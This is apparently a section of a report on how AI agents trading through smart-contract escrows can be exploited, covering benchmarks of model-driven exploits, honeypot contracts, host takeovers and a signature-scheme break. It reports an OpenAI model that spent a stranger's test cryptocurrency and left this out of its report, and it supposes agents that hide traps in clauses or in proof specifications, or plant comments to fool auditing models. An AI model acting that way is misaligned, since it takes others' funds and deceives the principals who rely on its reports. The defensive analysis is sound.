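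OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, criticised EVMbench's data. Most of the audit reports were public before the leading models' training ended, so a model might remember a flaw instead of discovering it. OpenZeppelin also found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. One would have let a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract rejects the second cancellation.

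*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. But when five models each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

This seems to contradict the SCONE-bench results, but the tests differed in at least two ways. Peng and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview, and their agents had to obtain the tokens for each attack themselves, whereas every agent in the original SCONE-bench started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. A wealthy counterparty would also start with ample funds, so the result of zero in 110 probably understates the risk.

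### Thefts from contracts with hidden source code

Real thefts show how much money a flaw in a contract can lose, but rarely how the thief found the flaw. In June 2026 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis identified five platforms that had lost money through contracts whose source code was not public. The largest loss was at Truebit, where a thief took $26.2 million on 8 January 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) gives a similar figure. The Truebit contract dated from 2021, and DL News found no public record of an outside audit.

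Keeping source code private offers little protection on a blockchain, because the compiled code that the network's computers run is still public. Software can translate the compiled code into a more readable form, which a language model can search for mistakes. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* that concealment can hide critical flaws. An agent that can't see a contract's source code therefore has good reason to refuse the deal.

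AI makes this kind of search faster, but that doesn't prove that a model helped with any of the five thefts. The public record of a theft includes the transactions but not the work that led up to them. Truebit was one of the 12 cases in the May version of SCONE-bench, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it. Anthropic released both after the theft. None of its earlier models in the test succeeded in eight attempts, which is weak evidence that the thief did not rely on a publicly available model alone.

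An agent can also take money even when its principal is honest. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. A counterparty's good reputation therefore doesn't guarantee that its agent won't exploit a flaw.

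### Contracts that trap their readers

Even when a contract's code is public, an agent has to understand it. A trap contract, often called a honeypot, takes money from people who read code fairly well but not well enough. Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, describe three stages:

1. The creator publishes a contract with an apparent mistake and puts some money in it as bait.
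2. A reader spots the mistake and sends money to the contract, expecting to get more back.
3. A less obvious feature of the code blocks the payout, and the creator withdraws both the bait and the reader's money.

In a simple version, a contract holding $1,000 appears to pay everything it has to anyone who sends at least that much. A reader sends $1,000 and expects to receive $2,000. But the blockchain adds the payment to the balance before running the code, so the contract compares the $1,000 payment with a balance of $2,000 and pays nothing.

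Other traps rely on faults in the compiler, the program that translates source code into the form a blockchain runs, or on information that a popular website for viewing contracts leaves out. Torres and colleagues searched more than two million contracts with an automated tool and identified 690 traps, though a manual check confirmed only 87% of the contracts the tool flagged. The traps' creators had made more than $90,000 from 240 victims.

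Those victims were trying to take money that wasn't theirs, but the same trick could work on an honest buyer. Suppose the seller's agent drafts an escrow for the $1,000 dataset with a clause that refunds the buyer if the file has too few rows. If skilled enough, it could write the clause so that the refund condition can never be met. The buyer's agent would read the clause as protection and sign.

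The buyer's agent could test the clause by running the contract in a simulation, submitting a bad file and trying to claim the refund. This catches a clause that never works, but it could miss one that fails only on a certain date or for a particular buyer.

The published source code may also differ from the code the blockchain runs. Some websites check that the two match, but *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* found 19 flaws in three of them and reports that scammers were already using such tricks. An agent can do its own check by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the code on the blockchain.

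### Breaking into the host

Sound contract code is not enough if the counterparty can take over the computer that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a similar attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the newer model's record at 12 out of 12.

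AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A well-run host would be harder to break into. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so attacking a host that holds a single $1,000 deposit would be profitable with a success rate above 17%, and a busy host would hold many deposits.

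A contract host also has to keep strangers' contracts apart. If the contracts are written in JavaScript, this separation depends on the engine that runs them. ExploitBench tests models on 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser and many servers. The models receive both the flawed version and the repair. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September 2026.

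An attacker with that much control could ignore the object-capability rules, because those rules rely on the engine to make references impossible to forge. The test also suggests that a host has very little time to install a patch once it is public, since models can use the patch to find the flaw.

Finding unknown flaws in real systems is harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on FrontierCyber, a set of such tasks on real software and hardware.

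| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Hijacking one machine achieves little on a blockchain, but a flaw in software that most operators run could affect most of them at once. Sealed hardware is meant to protect a contract even if someone takes over the rest of the machine, but the attacks described earlier can defeat it.

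Companies that hold assets for many customers are especially tempting targets. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever and links it to North Korea. The $6.4 billion stolen is more than twice the $2.5 billion that DL News reports for all thefts from crypto projects in 2025.

### Breaking the cryptography

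Contracts and hosts both rely on digital signatures to verify who authorised a payment. If a counterparty could forge the buyer's signature, it could approve a payment in the buyer's name even if the contract had no flaws.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. This signature scheme was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a reduction of far more than half.

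Nobody lost money, because HAWK was not yet in use. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. A contract that nobody can change would be at greater risk, because it couldn't switch to another signature scheme if someone broke its own. A contract that lasts two days carries much less of this risk than one that holds money for years.

### Reviewed templates

The simplest defence against flawed code is to write less of it, for example by using an escrow template that experts have reviewed. Two agents would then only have to fill in the names, price and deadline.

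Experience with curl, a widely used data transfer program, suggests that repeated review leaves little for a stronger model to find. Its developers had reportedly checked the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model then reported five problems, one a minor flaw and four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But review can also miss a serious weakness for years, as it did with HAWK.

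Attackers also have more reason to study a popular template. If 10,000 trades of $1,000 each use the same code, one flaw puts $10 million at risk, even if each trade has its own contract. In one SCONE-bench case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every contract with the same weakness.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Developers do this before they release the code, unlike the Airlock, which checks a proof for each action. For an escrow, the specification might say that:

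- the contract never pays out more than it received
- only the buyer and the seller can receive money
- the seller gets the stated price if the evaluator approves the work, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund

If the proof is correct, no counterparty, however capable, can make the program violate these rules. A proof can also rule out errors such as the one at Truebit, where a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

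A proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. The sample code for ERC-8183 could satisfy all three rules above and still let the provider raise the price at the last moment, as described earlier. To catch that, the specification would also need a rule that the client never pays more than it agreed to. An agent better at spotting such gaps could leave the rule out on purpose and present the proof as evidence that the contract is safe.

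A proof about the source code also assumes that the compiler works correctly, and some of the traps that Torres and colleagues found exploited compiler faults. Developers can avoid this assumption by proving that the compiled code follows the rules. But no proof about the contract protects a buyer whose signing key has been stolen, or stops a dishonest evaluator from approving an empty file. If an administrator can replace the code, the proof applies only until they do.

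### Limits on value and speed

Capping how much a contract can hold makes an attack less worthwhile. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held, with no meaningful link to the complexity of the code.

The models' search for new flaws gives a rough idea of how low a cap would have to be. They found two flawed contracts in 2,849, so each $1.22 scan had about a 0.07% chance of success. If every contract had held $1,000, a scan would have brought in 70 cents on average, less than it cost. At $10,000 per contract, it would have brought in $7.

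Those figures come from 2025 models that searched contracts at random. Newer models probably find more flaws. A counterparty in a particular trade can also choose its target, and if it wrote the code, it may already know where the flaw is. Peng and colleagues note that in EVMbench's own tests, hints raised a model's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. A low cap therefore discourages outsiders more than it discourages the counterparty.

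Delaying payouts gives people time to react to a theft. Suppose a shared escrow service holds $10 million and pays out no more than $50,000 an hour. If its operators notice a theft after six hours and stop all payments, the thief gets at most $300,000. Without the limit, the thief could take all $10 million in one transaction.

However, someone must have the power to stop payments, and that person could misuse it to hold honest traders' money hostage. Making the pause end automatically after a few days and giving nobody the power to redirect the money would reduce this danger. Delays also lock up honest traders' funds for longer, and the limit could hold up payments on a busy day.

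### Can defenders keep up?

The people who write and check contracts can use the same models as attackers, and they can act first. Suppose a contract has one flaw, and each check by either side has an even chance of finding it. If the defender checks once before the contract opens and the attacker checks once afterwards, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time. If each side checks five times, this falls to about 3%, because the defender has almost certainly found the flaw first.

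This calculation assumes that every check is independent and that both sides are equally likely to find the flaw. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, four of the 22 real flaws escaped every model, so running those models again would probably not have helped much. If the attacker has a better model that can find such a flaw, the weaker side can lose the money no matter how many times it checks.

A principal can use different models for trading and for checking contracts. A firm with a cheap purchasing agent can pay for one audit by the best model available. An audit costing a few dollars would be reasonable for a $1,000 dataset but not for a ten-cent purchase, which has to rely on a template that someone else has checked.

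A counterparty could mislead an auditing model just as it could mislead an AI evaluator. For example, a comment in the code might claim that experts have already approved the code, so software should remove all comments before the model reads it. Peng and colleagues tested a related trick on AI judges by adding a false claim of correctness to wrong audit reports. GPT-5 accepted 3.3% of these reports, and two newer models accepted 0.8%.

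Access to the best models also affects whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. AI companies try to block attacks while helping defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who fails can reword the request and try again, or use a model with downloadable weights, which no company monitors. In AISI's 2025 tests, such models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at cyberattacks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

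Defenders have used the new models to find many flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from higher spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models.

Finding a flaw helps only if someone can fix it. Nominis (2026), which tracks cryptocurrency thefts, reports that attackers in June 2026 concentrated on contracts that developers had retired but left running. One of them, Aztec Connect, could not be changed, so nobody could have repaired it.

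Old contracts also have to withstand models that did not exist when their developers checked them, as Truebit's did for more than four years. An escrow for the dataset might hold money for only two days. A new model is unlikely to come out in that time, so an audit with the best available model addresses most of the risk. It would not protect against a counterparty with access to a stronger, unreleased model.
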